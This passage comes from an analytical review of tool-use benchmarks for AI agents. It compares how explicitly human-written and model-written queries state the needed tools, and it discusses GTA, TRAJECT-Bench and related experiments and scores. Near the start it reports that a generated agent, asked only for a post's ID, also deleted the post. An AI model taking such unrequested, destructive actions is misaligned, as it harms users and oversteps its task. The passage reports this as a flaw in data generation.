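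Crouse and colleagues eventually needed both the instruction and an automatic filter to get usable requests. With the filter alone, the model tended to produce calls that didn't fit the request. In one case, the user asks for the ID of the latest post on a Twitter account, and the agent looks it up and then deletes the post, a step the request neither mentions nor requires.

They also remark that solving a query can require a first call it doesn't request, such as creating the blank business card, and that this step is intuitive to people but hard to elicit from language models, especially small ones. They give no success rates for this observation. If it holds more widely, any recipe in which a model records the solutions will tend to lose queries with implicit first calls, because the filter removes queries the model fails to solve.

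The reply is therefore mostly right, but a one-line instruction to avoid hints may not be enough. None of these papers compares how explicit queries are when people and a language model write them with the same tools and instructions. API-Bank would allow such a comparison, because students wrote its test queries and ChatGPT wrote its training queries, but Li and colleagues didn't make it. Later pipelines change how queries are generated to remove the hints.

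When the tools are chosen first and an AI model then writes a query to fit them, the query is likely to spell out the steps. Examples are easy to find in ToolBench and m&m's, but the claim that AI-generated queries often do this still has no figure to support it.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

All four benchmarks date from 2023 or early 2024, and the models that wrote their queries are now several generations old. The benchmarks are still well known. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still presents ToolBench when introducing tool use, but this doesn't show that anyone uses the benchmark to test current agents.

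Crouse and colleagues list StableToolBench, a 2024 successor to ToolBench with some of the same authors, among the popular benchmarks for tool-using agents. Their own experiments instead use τ-bench, ACEBench and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, two of whose authors also worked on APIBench. Evidence about which benchmarks are in current use is limited, and a benchmark from 2026 does not necessarily have ToolBench's faults just because a language model wrote its queries.

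## GTA, a benchmark of human-written queries

Wang and colleagues built GTA (General Tool Agents) as an alternative to benchmarks with AI-generated queries. People wrote all 229 of its queries and recorded a solution to each. Every task includes one or two images, and the agent has 14 working tools that read and describe images, search the web, do calculations, and draw or edit pictures. When the paper came out in July 2024, GPT-4 got fewer than half of the answers right, and most other models got fewer than a quarter.

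Wang and colleagues attribute the low scores to the tasks' combination of implicit steps, real tools and images. Only the implicit steps depend on how a query is worded, so the argument about AI-generated queries holds only if those steps lower scores on their own.

### Three rules for a query

A GTA query must be solvable with the benchmark's tools, must not state the steps, and must have a real purpose. Wang and colleagues remark that it is hard to meet all three requirements at once. A writer has to think about the tools to make sure they are sufficient, then write the query as if unaware of them.

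For each query, the writers also recorded the tools it needs, two or more solution steps, and the answer. For questions that require a web search, they saved the page's address and a screenshot showing the answer.

The first two rules are fairly easy to check by running the tools and looking for obvious hints in the wording. The third is vaguer. When Wang and colleagues compare GTA with earlier benchmarks, they count a query as "real-world" only if solving it would help people and its wording leaves both the tools and the steps implicit. This definition assumes that real users seldom name the tools or steps, which is the third premise of the argument. They don't support this assumption with a sample of real users' requests.

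### From 15 examples to 229 tasks

Experts first wrote 15 example queries, or exemplars. Annotators then wrote ten new queries for each exemplar: six with the same tools in a different scenario, two with one tool replaced, and two with tools added or removed. Using each exemplar once would produce only 150 new queries, so the annotators presumably used some more than once.

In one exemplar, a 23-year-old woman supplies a photo of a fruit and asks how many grams of it would meet her recommended intake of vitamin C. The agent has to recognise an orange, look up its vitamin C content (53 milligrams per 100 grams) and the recommended intake (75 milligrams), and calculate the answer, 142 grams. A new query with the same three tools shows a dairy cow and asks for the most gallons of milk it can produce in 725 days, according to the trade group Midwest Dairy. If the writer replaces the search tool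 with the counting tool, the new query is about the price of the apples in a photo.

These annotators started with a set of tools and looked for a scenario to fit it, which is tools-first generation with a person instead of a language model. The queries can be just as contrived, since few people need to know the maximum output of one cow over 725 days. But the cow query is implicit, because it mentions neither a search nor a calculation and leaves the agent to identify the animal. Starting from tools therefore doesn't force a writer to spell out the steps. GTA's annotators had mostly implicit examples to imitate, whereas ChatGPT had several explicit ones when it wrote queries for ToolBench, so the examples may matter as much as whether a person or a model writes the queries.

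Explicit wording can also carry over from an exemplar to the queries based on it. The exemplar about the cartoon and its title led to a query that also reads like a list of steps. It asks for a short poem about a landscape, an ink-drawing version of the picture, and the poem placed in the upper right corner in font size 10.

The method also makes solutions repetitive. Each exemplar and its ten new queries share at most five sets of tools, so Wang and colleagues' complaint that AI-generated queries have monotonous solutions could also apply to GTA. Most solutions are also short. They take two to eight steps, mostly two to four, and the reference chains average 2.4 calls. Of the 229 tasks, 17 use a single tool, 147 use two different tools, 50 use three, and 15 use four.

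### Making a web search necessary

The annotators had to tie search questions to a source or a date, as in the pork-mince query, so that a model couldn't answer from memory and the correct answer wouldn't change. Under their instructions, they couldn't ask which city Tsinghua University is in, for example, but they could ask about its place in the 2023 QS university rankings.

A query that names a source doesn't always require a search. One of the approved examples asks how long Trump's term in office is, according to Wikipedia, which a model can answer from memory. The question also gives no date, so Trump's second term has since made it ambiguous. Another query includes a picture of a computer processor and asks how many cores it has. An agent that reads the product name off the chip may be able to give the number without searching, and would get full marks for the answer.

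Including a date in a query fixes the correct answer, but the web page that contains the answer can still change. One query asks how many Boeing 787-8 aircraft an airline owned on December 31, 2023. The annotators found the answer, 36, on Wikipedia's page about All Nippon Airways, which editors can update whenever the fleet changes. An agent that searches the live web in 2026 may find a different number, so the task may have become harder for reasons unrelated to planning.

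### Recording the solutions

Three annotators with computer science backgrounds recorded the reference chains. GPT-4 had drafted a chain for each query as a guide to the format. The annotators followed the query writers' notes, called the tools themselves, and saved each call's arguments and result. They were to discard any query for which a tool misread an image.

This filter makes it somewhat fairer to test agents with imperfect tools, because at least one series of calls should lead to the right answer. The tools can still disadvantage an agent that takes a different route, or that calls the same tool with slightly different arguments and gets a worse result. The filter also doesn't guarantee that every tool result is accurate, as the wrong description of the egg box shows.

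The main answer score covers only the 172 tasks that end in text. Some have a single correct answer and are marked right or wrong. Others are open-ended, such as asking what to avoid according to a warning sign. For these, a program rates how close the agent's answer is in meaning to each of three reference answers, from 0 to 1, and keeps the highest score. A wrong answer on the right subject can therefore earn partial credit.

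The main score leaves out the other 57 tasks, which end in an image. One of them is the chart query that Wang and colleagues use to show how GTA differs from other benchmarks. They give a separate formula for these image tasks, which compares the arguments of the agent's image-making calls with those in the reference chain and multiplies the similarities. For example, if an agent's two calls score 0.9 and 0.8, it gets 0.72. If it leaves out one of the image tools, it gets zero.

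### The results from 2024

Wang and colleagues tested 16 models. On final answers, GPT-4 scored 46.59% and GPT-4o 41.52%. No other model reached 25%, and the weakest, Yi-6B, scored 0.58%. The table gives results for seven of the larger models. The first four columns of figures come from step-by-step mode, in which the model always sees a correct history, and the last comes from end-to-end mode.

| Model | Steps without errors | Tool choice | Arguments | Summing up | Final answers |
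|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.2% | 61.4% | 37.9% | 75.0% | 46.6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 70.4% | 35.2% | 72.8% | 41.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.6% | 42.9% | 20.8% | 60.2% | 23.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 64.8% | 54.4% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 23.4% |
| Mistral Large | 59.0% | 38.4% | 11.1% | 68.0% | 17.1% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 48.8% | 25.0% | 7.9% | 68.7% | 13.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 47.6% | 36.8% | 4.3% | 69.1% | 8.3% |

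Every model in the table did worse on filling in arguments than on any other part of the task. GPT-4 chose the right tool in 61.4% of steps but got the arguments right in only 37.88%. This is some evidence against the idea that GTA mainly tests planning, since filling in arguments isn't planning.

### How much of the failure is planning

The wording of GTA's queries does seem to obscure which tools are needed. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization*, which tests ways of shortening an agent's tool list, provides some evidence for this from 112 GTA tasks of three types. One method keeps the tools whose descriptions share the most words with a sample of the queries. All seven models tested did worse with these lists than with all 14 tools, and none did better than with a random list. A second method, which matches meanings instead of words, did worse than the random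 list for every model. Both methods should have worked well if the wording pointed plainly to the necessary tools.

Of the four step-by-step measures, Wang and colleagues found that argument accuracy correlated most strongly with final scores, so agents don't necessarily fail because the tools are hidden. They call this a "buckets effect", because an agent's weakest skill limits its final score as the shortest stave limits how much water a bucket holds. Llama 3 70B, for instance, chose the right tool more often than the much smaller Qwen1.5 14B (37% against 19%), but it was worse at arguments and got fewer final answers right (8% against 12%).

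Claude 3 Opus shows the same pattern with higher scores. It was seven points behind GPT-4 on tool choice and about level with it on summarizing, but its argument accuracy was less than half of GPT-4's, and its final answers were right about half as often (23.4% against 46.6%). A difference in planning is unlikely to explain most of the gap in final answers.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, though. Calculated from the published scores, it is about 0.98 for arguments and 0.90 for tool choice. Models that are good at one tend to be good at the other, so comparing 16 models can't separate the two very well.

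An agent that calls the wrong tool can hardly supply the right arguments, so a wrong call probably lowers both its tool-choice score and its argument score. If so, GPT-4 chose the wrong tool in 39% of steps, chose the right tool but gave it the wrong arguments in 24%, and got both right in 38%. More of its errors would then come from choosing tools than from supplying arguments. The opposite would hold for GPT-4o, which chose the wrong tool in 30% of steps and gave the right tool the wrong arguments in 35%.

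Both measures are probably too strict as well. Suppose a task takes two calls and GPT-4 has a 37.88% chance of getting each one right. It would get both right only about 14% of the time, and would even choose both tools correctly only 38% of the time. Yet GPT-4's final score was 47%. Partial marks on open-ended questions may explain some of the difference, but many steps marked wrong must have been harmless. A search string can differ from the annotator's and still find the same page, and an agent can reach the answer with another tool. The step scores therefore show that GPT-4 had trouble with both planning and arguments, but not how much each problem lowered its final score.

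Some failures came from formatting rather than planning, and a clearer query wouldn't have prevented them. The models had to write a thought, the name of a tool and its input in a fixed layout, and the software couldn't run a call that broke the layout. General format errors made up 98% of Yi-6B's failed calls, and badly formatted arguments made up 83% of Claude 3 Opus's.

The cause of GPT-4's failures is less clear. Wang and colleagues attributed 70% of its failed calls to format, 4% to the format of the arguments, and 25% to other causes, mainly faults inside the tools. But when they sorted its errors into finer types, most were cases in which GPT-4 took no action or asked the user for something. Asking the user for a price shown in the user's photo is a planning failure, because a tool could have read the price, even if the software records the reply as wrongly formatted.

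Part of the gap between GPT-4's score and 100% comes from reading the tools' results and answering the question, rather than from planning. Even when GPT-4 received every correct call and result, it scored only 75% for summing them up in a final answer. If that score is comparable with the main one, perfect planning and arguments would have raised GPT-4 from about 47% to 75%, and the remaining 25 points come from this last step.

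The images and live tools also add difficulty. Most of the 16 models could read only text, so they depended on tools to describe the photos. Even with a fully explicit query, an agent could choose the right tool, get a poor description back, and answer wrongly.

### The missing control

Wang and colleagues tested only implicitly worded queries, so their results don't show how much that wording lowers scores. Measuring this would require a second version of each query that names the tools or lists the steps, with the same images, tools and correct answer. Comparing GTA scores with ToolBench scores can't replace this control, because the two benchmarks also differ in their tools, inputs and scoring.

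The query writers had noted the solution steps for every task, so most of the material for more explicit queries already existed. The query about the airline's aircraft could have been rewritten as an instruction to read the airline's name with the OCR tool (which recognises text in images) and then look up the number with GoogleSearch. The notes would have needed editing first, because some include results as well as steps. For example, the notes for the vitamin C task identify the fruit as an orange, so an agent given them would need one fewer call and would already have part of its search string.

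A full version of the experiment would test four wordings of each task, to separate the effect of naming the tools from the effect of listing the steps. A fifth wording, which rephrases the original without making it more explicit, would show how much rewording alone changes scores. Each model would attempt every version end to end several times, with the same instructions and list of tools.

If GPT-4's score had risen from 47% to about 75% on explicit queries, working out the plan would have been its main difficulty in the steps before the final answer. If it had risen only to 50%, GTA's low scores would mostly reflect problems with arguments, formatting and the tools themselves. The 2024 results are consistent with either outcome.

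The experiment with shorter tool lists comes closest to such a control because it removes some of the planning without changing the queries. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* proposes a method that keeps only the most useful tools for each type of task, based on how an agent's earlier tool results affected its answers. For tasks that involve reading text and doing arithmetic, the method left the agent with the OCR tool and one tool for calculation, so the agent had little choice of tools.

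Six of the seven models improved with the shorter lists, by between 4 and 12 percentage points. Qwen3-8B rose from 10.7% to 22.3%, and the best model, Qwen3.5-9B, rose from 40.2% to 45.5%. So having to choose among 14 tools lowers these models' scores, but all seven still failed more than half the tasks with most of the choice removed. A shorter list also gives the models less text to read, which may explain part of the improvement. These models are small, and large ones could respond differently.

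### Scores in 2026

Wang and colleagues now call the original benchmark GTA-Atomic, to distinguish it from the longer workflows they added in *GTA-2*. Their February 2026 leaderboard includes GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. *GTA-2*, published that April, reports that frontier models still score below 50% on the original tasks, so by that measure models have improved little in almost two years.

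Other researchers report higher scores with different software around the model. Zhang and Shou (2026), in *ReGRPO*, list GPT-4o at 41.52% in the original setup and 57.05% in HF Agent, a framework that has the model call tools by writing code. The queries are the same, so a change in the software and scoring was worth almost 16 points. (OpenAI also updated GPT-4o over time, so the two results may not come from exactly the same model.)

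The scoring probably differs too. All nine earlier results that Zhang and Shou list for HF Agent and two related systems correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 156. This suggests that someone marked 156 answers as right or wrong, whereas the original score averages over 172 tasks and gives partial marks. The figures below therefore give only a rough idea of progress.

| Agent | Final answers | Source |
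|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, original setup | 41.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen2-VL-7B in HF Agent | 42.3% | Zhang and Shou |
| GPT-4o in HF Agent | 57.1% | Zhang and Shou |
| GPT-4o-mini in HF Agent | 57.7% | Zhang and Shou |
| SPORT, a trained version of Qwen2-VL-7B | 60.3% | Zhang and Shou |
| ReGRPO, also based on Qwen2-VL-7B | 67.7% | Zhang and Shou |

Zhang and Shou trained their model, ReGRPO, to recover from failed calls. They took correct solutions to similar tasks and spoiled individual steps, for instance by shifting the part of an image that a tool reads or calling an unsuitable tool. They then ran the spoiled call and trained the model to diagnose and correct the failure. This first stage raised the score of an already trained version of Qwen2-VL-7B from 53.9% to 58.6%. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, raised it to 67.7%, or to 68.5% with an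 optional extra reward.

The mistakes in this training include planning mistakes, such as choosing the wrong tool, as well as wrong arguments and misread images. The improvement shows that recovering from errors matters on GTA, but not how much better planning contributed. The improvement also comes from practice with a particular set of tools, so a 7-billion-parameter model that beats GPT-4o on GTA may not be the better agent elsewhere.

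*Anticipatory Planning for Multimodal AI Agents* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tries to improve planning more directly. It trains an 8-billion-parameter model called TraceR1 to predict several steps ahead, carry out only the first, and then plan again. Wizwand's *Multimodal tool-use on GTA*, a web page of published results, lists TraceR1 at 56.7% and Qwen3-VL-8B, a model from the family TraceR1 is based on, at 49.2%. Planning ahead may account for much of that difference, but the second stage of TraceR1's training also rewarded accurate tool calls.

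The same page lists GPT-5 at 60.9%, GPT-4.1 at 58.4% and GPT-4o at 57.1%. GPT-5 is much stronger than GPT-4o, yet it scores less than four points higher, a far smaller gain than GPT-4o got from a change of setup. These figures date from March 2026, and stronger models have come out since, so they don't show how well the best current agents would do.

The meaning of "end to end" can vary between papers. *PAIR* (2026) answers the agent's tool calls from a store of recorded results instead of running the tools, and uses a looser rule for matching final answers. Recorded results stay the same when web pages change, and two agents making the same call get the same reply. But the store comes from the reference solutions, so it can't cover every reasonable call that the annotators didn't make.

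GTA has therefore remained fairly difficult, with the best of these scores at about two-thirds, but the reason is uncertain. Outdated web answers, weak image tools and strict answer matching could all lower the score of a model that plans well. These problems could explain the small gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5, but so could GPT-5 still having trouble finding the right tools.

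## Experiments that change the wording and keep the task

The second premise of the argument against AI-generated queries is that naming the tools or steps removes planning from the task. Testing this directly requires paired queries, which are two or more wordings of the same task with the same tools and correct outcome. GTA has no such pairs. Researchers can also keep the query unchanged and separately give the agent part of the solution, such as the correct tools or the whole plan.

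### How to read a gap in scores

Suppose an agent completes 80% of a set of tasks when the queries name the tools and 50% when they don't. We can attribute the 30-point drop to the agent having to work out which tools to use, and the remaining 20 points of failure to other causes, only if both wordings give the same facts and allow the same solutions.

A more explicit wording can easily give the agent a fact it would otherwise have to work out. If the pork-mince query named the dish, for example, the agent wouldn't have to interpret the photo. A vaguer wording can leave out a fact the agent needs. If the query didn't mention BBC Good Food, the agent might find a different recipe with a different amount of pork, and better planning wouldn't prevent that.

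A vaguer wording can let in new solutions too. A user who asks for hotel reviews from Priceline wants one particular source, while a user who asks for reviews from a travel site would accept several. If the scoring allows only the original tool, some good solutions count as failures and the gap looks too big. Scoring the outcome instead of the calls avoids most of this problem. Another remedy is to accept several equivalent tools for each need, as *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated* (2026) does for software that searches for tools. (The same conditions apply to the paired dialogues in RUT-Bench and the rewritten queries in MCP-Bench, two other tests of tool-using agents.)

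### Direct and indirect queries in TRAJECT-Bench

*TRAJECT-Bench*, by He, Dai and colleagues (2025), has the largest set of paired queries. They collected 1,228 tools from RapidAPI, the marketplace that also supplied ToolBench. They ran the tools, dropped those that failed, rewrote unclear descriptions, and tried to keep only one tool for each function.

The researchers listed typical kinds of task by hand for each of ten domains, such as travel, finance and music. A language model then chose tools to fit a given kind of task and filled in their arguments. This is still tools-first generation, although the task types should prevent the oddest combinations of tools. The tool chains range from three calls to more than ten.

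Each of 2,000 tool chains has two queries. The direct version states the need for each tool and its main arguments. The indirect version is supposed to convey the same requirements in everyday language, for example by asking for hotels with a good record rather than for hotels sorted by review score. A language model checked the chains and queries, and people then inspected them. Both versions come from the same generation process, so the comparison changes how explicit the query is but not its source.

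The paired tasks in TRAJECT-Bench contain only independent calls, which an agent can make in any order. They therefore test whether an agent can work out which tools to use, but not whether it can put the calls in the right order. The benchmark also has sequential tasks, in which one call depends on another, but these come in only one wording.

He and colleagues tested ten models. Each model received a query and all the tools in the query's domain, between 70 and 258, and wrote its full list of calls in a single reply. The table shows how often each model chose exactly the right set of tools, how often its arguments matched the reference, and how often another language model judged its final answer correct.

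| Model | Tools, direct | Tools, indirect | Arguments, direct | Arguments, indirect | Answers, direct | Answers, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1% | 44.2% | 83.5% | 78.5% | 91.1% | 49.8% |
| Claude 4 | 84.6% | 44.5% | 83.9% | 79.4% | 90.5% | 51.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 81.5% | 32.1% | 87.2% | 77.2% | 90.2% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 84.4% | 44.0% | 80.9% | 79.6% | 89.8% | 47.9% |
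| DeepSeek V3.1 | 83.3% | 43.9% | 82.9% | 75.7% | 88.9% | 45.8% |
| o4-mini | 82.3% | 37.6% | 82.4% | 72.6% | 86.3% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 81.7% | 15.5% | 81.9% | 62.6% | 83.4% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.4% | 21.6% | 78.4% | 66.6% | 78.2% | 26.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 65.2% | 17.4% | 71.5% | 67.1% | 72.6% | 38.7% |
| Claude 3.7 | 67.6% | 13.5% | 70.6% | 60.3% | 71.4% | 24.6% |
| Average | 78.7% | 31.4% | 80.3% | 72.0% | 84.2% | 41.5% |

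With indirect wording, the average share of correct final answers halves. Accuracy in choosing tools falls most, by 47 points, while argument accuracy falls by only 8. The argument score probably covers only correctly chosen tools, since every model's argument score on indirect queries is higher than its share of correct tools. If so, an agent that has found the right tool usually fills in the arguments correctly even when the user only hints at them.

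Models also fail in different ways on direct and indirect queries. When a model fails to choose the exact set of tools for a direct query, its list contains only about 11% of the right ones on average. Because a direct query spells out what it needs, missing nearly all the tools is more likely to result from a malformed reply or a faulty task than from a bad plan. On indirect queries, the failed lists contain about 44% of the right tools, so the models tend to understand part of the request and miss the rest.

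He and colleagues describe four common mistakes but do not report how often each occurs. Models confuse similar tools (such as the search tools for Spotify and YouTube Music), overlook what arguments a tool accepts, make unnecessary calls, and misread indirect queries. In one example of the last mistake, a family wants to stay "somewhere that past guests have loved". The model searches for locations on Priceline, but the reference solution is a hotel search sorted by reviews.

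Indirect wording lowers accuracy even more when a search program selects the tools before the model sees them. Across three such programs, each returning 20 tools, the share of right tools found fell from 89% for direct queries to 53% for indirect ones. Claude 4 then chose exactly the right tools for only 1% to 3% of the indirect queries. When it could search again at each step, it reached 47%. Most of the drop therefore came from searching only once, with the user's own words, and a different agent design could avoid it.

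### One pair in full

One pair from the travel domain shows how closely the two wordings match. The reference chain has three calls:

1. Get the reviews of hotel number 700022612 from Priceline, in English or French, from verified guests only, with a limit of 100.
2. List the languages that Booking.com supports.
3. List the cities in a cost-of-living database.

In the direct query, the user is arranging travel and asks for hotel reviews from Priceline.com, the languages Booking.com supports, and the city list for cost-of-living comparisons. Each part matches one tool, and two parts name the service.

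In the indirect query, a user planning a fall trip wants the agent to scan recent guest feedback from "a major U.S. hotel aggregator" and summarise the pros and cons of central hotels. The agent should then check which languages "the leading global booking portal" supports on its site and app, excluding automatic translation, and note any gaps. Finally, it should draw up a short list of major cities for comparing the cost of living.

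The indirect version is harder to match with tools, but it also has different valid solutions. Hotels.com fits the description of a major American hotel site too, and TRAJECT-Bench has tools for it. An agent that chose one of those tools would be doing what the user asked, but its choice would count as wrong.

The indirect version also adds requests about pros and cons, central locations, the app and automatic translation, none of which are in the direct query. The reference solution doesn't cover them. Its language call returns a plain list of 45 languages. Its review call returns an error because it found no reviews, so the recorded answer is that no reviews are available.

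Neither version gives the hotel number that the first call requires. An agent can't guess 700022612, so it can't reproduce this call however explicit the wording is. Some of the failures on direct queries may therefore come from missing information.

A pair of shopping queries has a similar mismatch. In the direct query, the user asks for auto-complete suggestions from Wayfair and Asos, and for Asos's product categories. In the indirect one, the user has a tight budget and wants the agent to flag anything that is clearly better value. None of the three reference tools returns a price, so a sensible agent would search for actual products, which would again count against it.

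Two pairs can't show how common this is among 2,000. Another of He and colleagues' scores offers a rough check because it doesn't depend on matching the reference chain. A language model rated how well each list of calls would solve the query, apparently on a ten-point scale, and the average rating fell from 8.0 for direct queries to 3.4 for indirect ones. If agents were mostly finding good alternatives, the rating should have fallen less. However, it would also fall if the indirect queries asked for things no tool could supply.

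Indirect wording clearly makes these tasks much harder, but the 43-point gap in final answers probably overstates the effect of having to work out which tools to use.

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) also reworded requests, in a small simulated environment where the tools never fail unexpectedly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on clearly worded tasks about places and simple calculations, then tested it on vaguer versions that used colloquial phrasing, rhetorical questions or indirect references. Accuracy fell whether they had trained the model on worked examples or by reinforcement learning. Some of the vaguer requests also leave out names, so this experiment may also have changed the facts given in the requests.

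### Giving the agent the right tools

Keeping the query the same and changing the tool list avoids the problem of matching two wordings. For *TheMCPCompany*, Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues (2025) simulated a software company whose services offer thousands of tools through MCP. They adapted 175 office tasks from an earlier benchmark and marked a small set of tools sufficient to complete each task. In one condition the agent received only those tools, and in the other it had to find tools by typing searches into a tool finder.

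Half of each score comes from partial credit for reaching checkpoints, and the other half from finishing the whole task.

| Model | Searching for tools | Given the right tools | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.3 | 54.5 | 2.1 |
| o3 | 45.4 | 50.6 | 5.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48.8 | 56.4 | 7.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 48.7 | 57.3 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.1 | 46.8 | 9.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 32.1 | 49.3 | 17.2 |

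This comparison meets both conditions for interpreting a gap in scores, because the task description stays the same and agents are scored on what they achieve, whichever tools they use. GPT-5's searches found only 59% of the marked tools, but it lost just two points, presumably because other tools or its own code could often do the job. Scoring it on whether it matched the marked tools would have made its performance look much worse.

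The average gap of 8.4 points is far smaller than the one in TRAJECT-Bench. It measures how much having to find the tools lowers scores, including any failures of the tool finder. It doesn't measure the difficulty of putting the calls in order, which the agent had to do in both conditions. Even with the right tools, no model fully completed more than 48% of the tasks, so most of the difficulty in these tasks lies somewhere other than finding the tools.

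Esfandiarpoor and colleagues also wrote tasks for Microsoft's Azure cloud platform. The three best models completed nine of ten tasks that asked for one specific action, such as deleting a resource, but only one of seven that set a higher-level goal, such as fixing a broken app. The higher-level goals leave more of the plan unstated, but fixing an app also takes more calls, more diagnosis and some code. Because the two groups contain different tasks, the difference in scores doesn't measure how much harder a task becomes when the model has to infer the plan.

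In a related experiment, *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the documents they needed instead of the tools. The agents handle requests from a bank's customers, and normally must search about 700 documents for the bank's rules and some of the tools. They completed 19% of tasks on average with the best search method, and 32% when given exactly the documents they needed. The documents also contain fees, interest rates and eligibility rules, so the 13-point gap reflects the difficulty of finding facts as well as tools.

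One of their failed tasks shows how a user's list of actions can mislead an agent. A customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit, but the bank automatically rejects increases while a dispute is pending. Many agents handle the requests in the order the customer makes them. The query states the actions, but the agent has to work out the right order from the bank's rules.

### Giving the agent the plan

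Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, tested how an agent performs when it doesn't have to work out any of the steps. In their 114 telephone-support tasks, the agent and a simulated customer each have their own tools. For instance, the agent can turn on roaming for the customer's line, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode on the phone. A task succeeds if the phone works at the end.

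In one version, the agent received a plan listing the correct sequence of tool calls, including those the customer had to make. It still had to talk the customer through their part. Both GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better with the plan, and o4-mini gained more. The customer, the fault and the test of success stayed the same, so the comparison is a fair measure of how much the plan helped. If the plan also gave the arguments for each call, though, the agent didn't have to work those out either.

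Getting the customer to carry out the plan was a separate difficulty. When the agent could operate all the tools itself and had no customer to guide, GPT-4.1 gained 18 points and o4-mini gained 25.

Barres and colleagues also wrote a more detailed version of the company's support policy, with a specific workflow for each type of problem. Agents without the plan did slightly better with this version, but agents with the plan did worse. The researchers suspect that two sets of instructions confused them. These scores are mostly of historical interest now, because AIMS's *tau2-bench*, a page in a Stanford catalogue of benchmark data, lists the benchmark as saturated.

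A correct plan alone can also make an agent do worse. In *InnovatorBench*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) set agents 20 research tasks based on published work on language models, such as filtering training data or designing a reward for reinforcement learning. Their hints describe the reference solution, and they estimate that an experienced researcher who followed a hint could earn about 80% of the score. They tested the hints on one model, Claude Sonnet 4.

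| Type of task | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | 25.5 | 15.2 |
| Filtering data | 30.9 | 16.9 |
| Augmenting data | 22.7 | 1.0 |
| Designing a loss function (the error that training reduces) | 13.0 | 22.7 |
| Designing a reward | 11.6 | 15.1 |
| Building software around a model | 36.6 | 21.0 |
| Weighted average | 24.0 | 13.9 |

If the change in the average measured how much having to infer the plan lowers the score, the reduction would be about minus 10 points, which makes no sense. Wu and colleagues explain that the hint helped on loss design and reward design because the agent no longer had to invent a method. On the data tasks, the agent tried to reproduce the reference method exactly and made coding errors. Without the hint, it chose simpler methods that it could carry out.

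With one model and only a few tasks of each type, chance could account for much of the individual results. But the explanation is plausible, and it applies to tool use as well. A query that names the steps saves the agent from having to choose them, but it can also rule out an easier route. An agent that makes its own plan can avoid tools it handles badly, while one that follows an explicit query may have to use them.

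### Whether hints change the ranking

Hints don't help all models equally. In TheMCPCompany, GPT-5 mini gained eight times as much as GPT-5 from receiving the right tools. GPT-5 ranked first when the models had to search for tools, but third behind the two Claude models when they were given the right ones. The top three scores in each condition are within four points, so their order could easily change in another run. The gap between GPT-5 mini's gain and GPT-5's is much less likely to be due to chance.

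Shi and colleagues found a similar reversal among newer models. When agents searched the bank's documents through a command line, GPT-5.2, set to reason at length, came first with 25.5% of tasks completed, and Claude Opus 4.5 completed 24.7%. When agents were given the right documents, which makes persistent searching less of an advantage, Claude Opus 4.5 led with 39.7% and GPT-5.2 came fifth out of six with 32.7%.

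Model rankings change less in TRAJECT-Bench. The correlation between the rankings on direct and indirect queries is about 0.87 for final answers. The top two models swap places, and Kimi K2 drops from third to sixth.

However, models that choose tools about equally well on direct queries can differ widely on indirect ones. Seven of the ten models choose exactly the right set of tools for 81% to 85% of direct queries, but the same seven range from 15.5% to 44.5% on indirect queries. GPT-5 mini and o4-mini are less than one percentage point apart on direct queries and 22 points apart on indirect ones. A benchmark of explicit queries could therefore rank models roughly correctly but be little help in choosing between two with similar scores.

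### Questions written by people and by models

None of these experiments compares queries written by humans with queries written by AI. There seems to be no published test of tool use that does so while keeping the skill and the tools the same. The closest evidence comes from other language tasks.

*What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025) compares human-written and model-written versions of two reading tests. CondaQA tests whether a reader understands negation, and DROP requires counting or arithmetic based on a passage. Models generally scored higher on the model-written versions, with one exception. On CondaQA, the ranking of the models also changed. The scores may be higher partly because of a known bias, in which a model does unusually well on questions it wrote.

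How closely a generated test ranks models as a human-written test does can depend on which model writes the questions. In *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025), the correlation with human-written questions was 0.92 for questions by Llama 4 Maverick but only 0.74 for questions by GPT-4.1 mini. One set of GPT-4.1 mini's questions was so easy that every model scored close to 100%, leaving almost no differences to rank them by.

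*Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) examines systems that search documents before answering, and describes a difference in wording closer to the complaint about tool-use queries. On three of its four datasets, the generated questions were more specific and technical than the human ones, and real users' questions were often general or vague. The exception was SQuAD, a reading test whose human questions are very specific. Their writers had the passage in front of them, much as a tools-first writer has the tool descriptions.

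These comparisons make it plausible that AI-generated tool-use queries are easier than human ones, but they can't show that the plan causes the difference. The questions involve no tools, and the human and generated questions ask about different things, whereas a test of wording needs pairs that ask for the same thing.

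## Single-step tasks and short solutions

An explicit query can reduce the planning an agent has to do, but a task that takes one call requires very little planning anyway. Short solutions and explicit wording often occur together. *SciToolAgent-Evo* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of scientific tools, criticises earlier benchmarks for short tool chains and for task descriptions that contain tool names.

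### What one call can show

In a one-call task, the agent has to decide whether it needs a tool, choose one, fill in the arguments and read the result. This can be difficult even with a single call. The zoo query in APIBench, for example, requires the agent to pick a suitable model from a large library. Failures are fairly easy to diagnose because they have only a few possible causes.

A one-call task can't show whether the agent would make several calls in the right order or use the result of one call in the next. Suppose a researcher split the pork-mince task in two. In the first half, the agent gets the photo and has to name the dish. In the second, it has to find how much pork mince BBC Good Food's mapo tofu needs. An agent could solve both halves and still fail the original task by searching for "pork mince" before looking at the photo.

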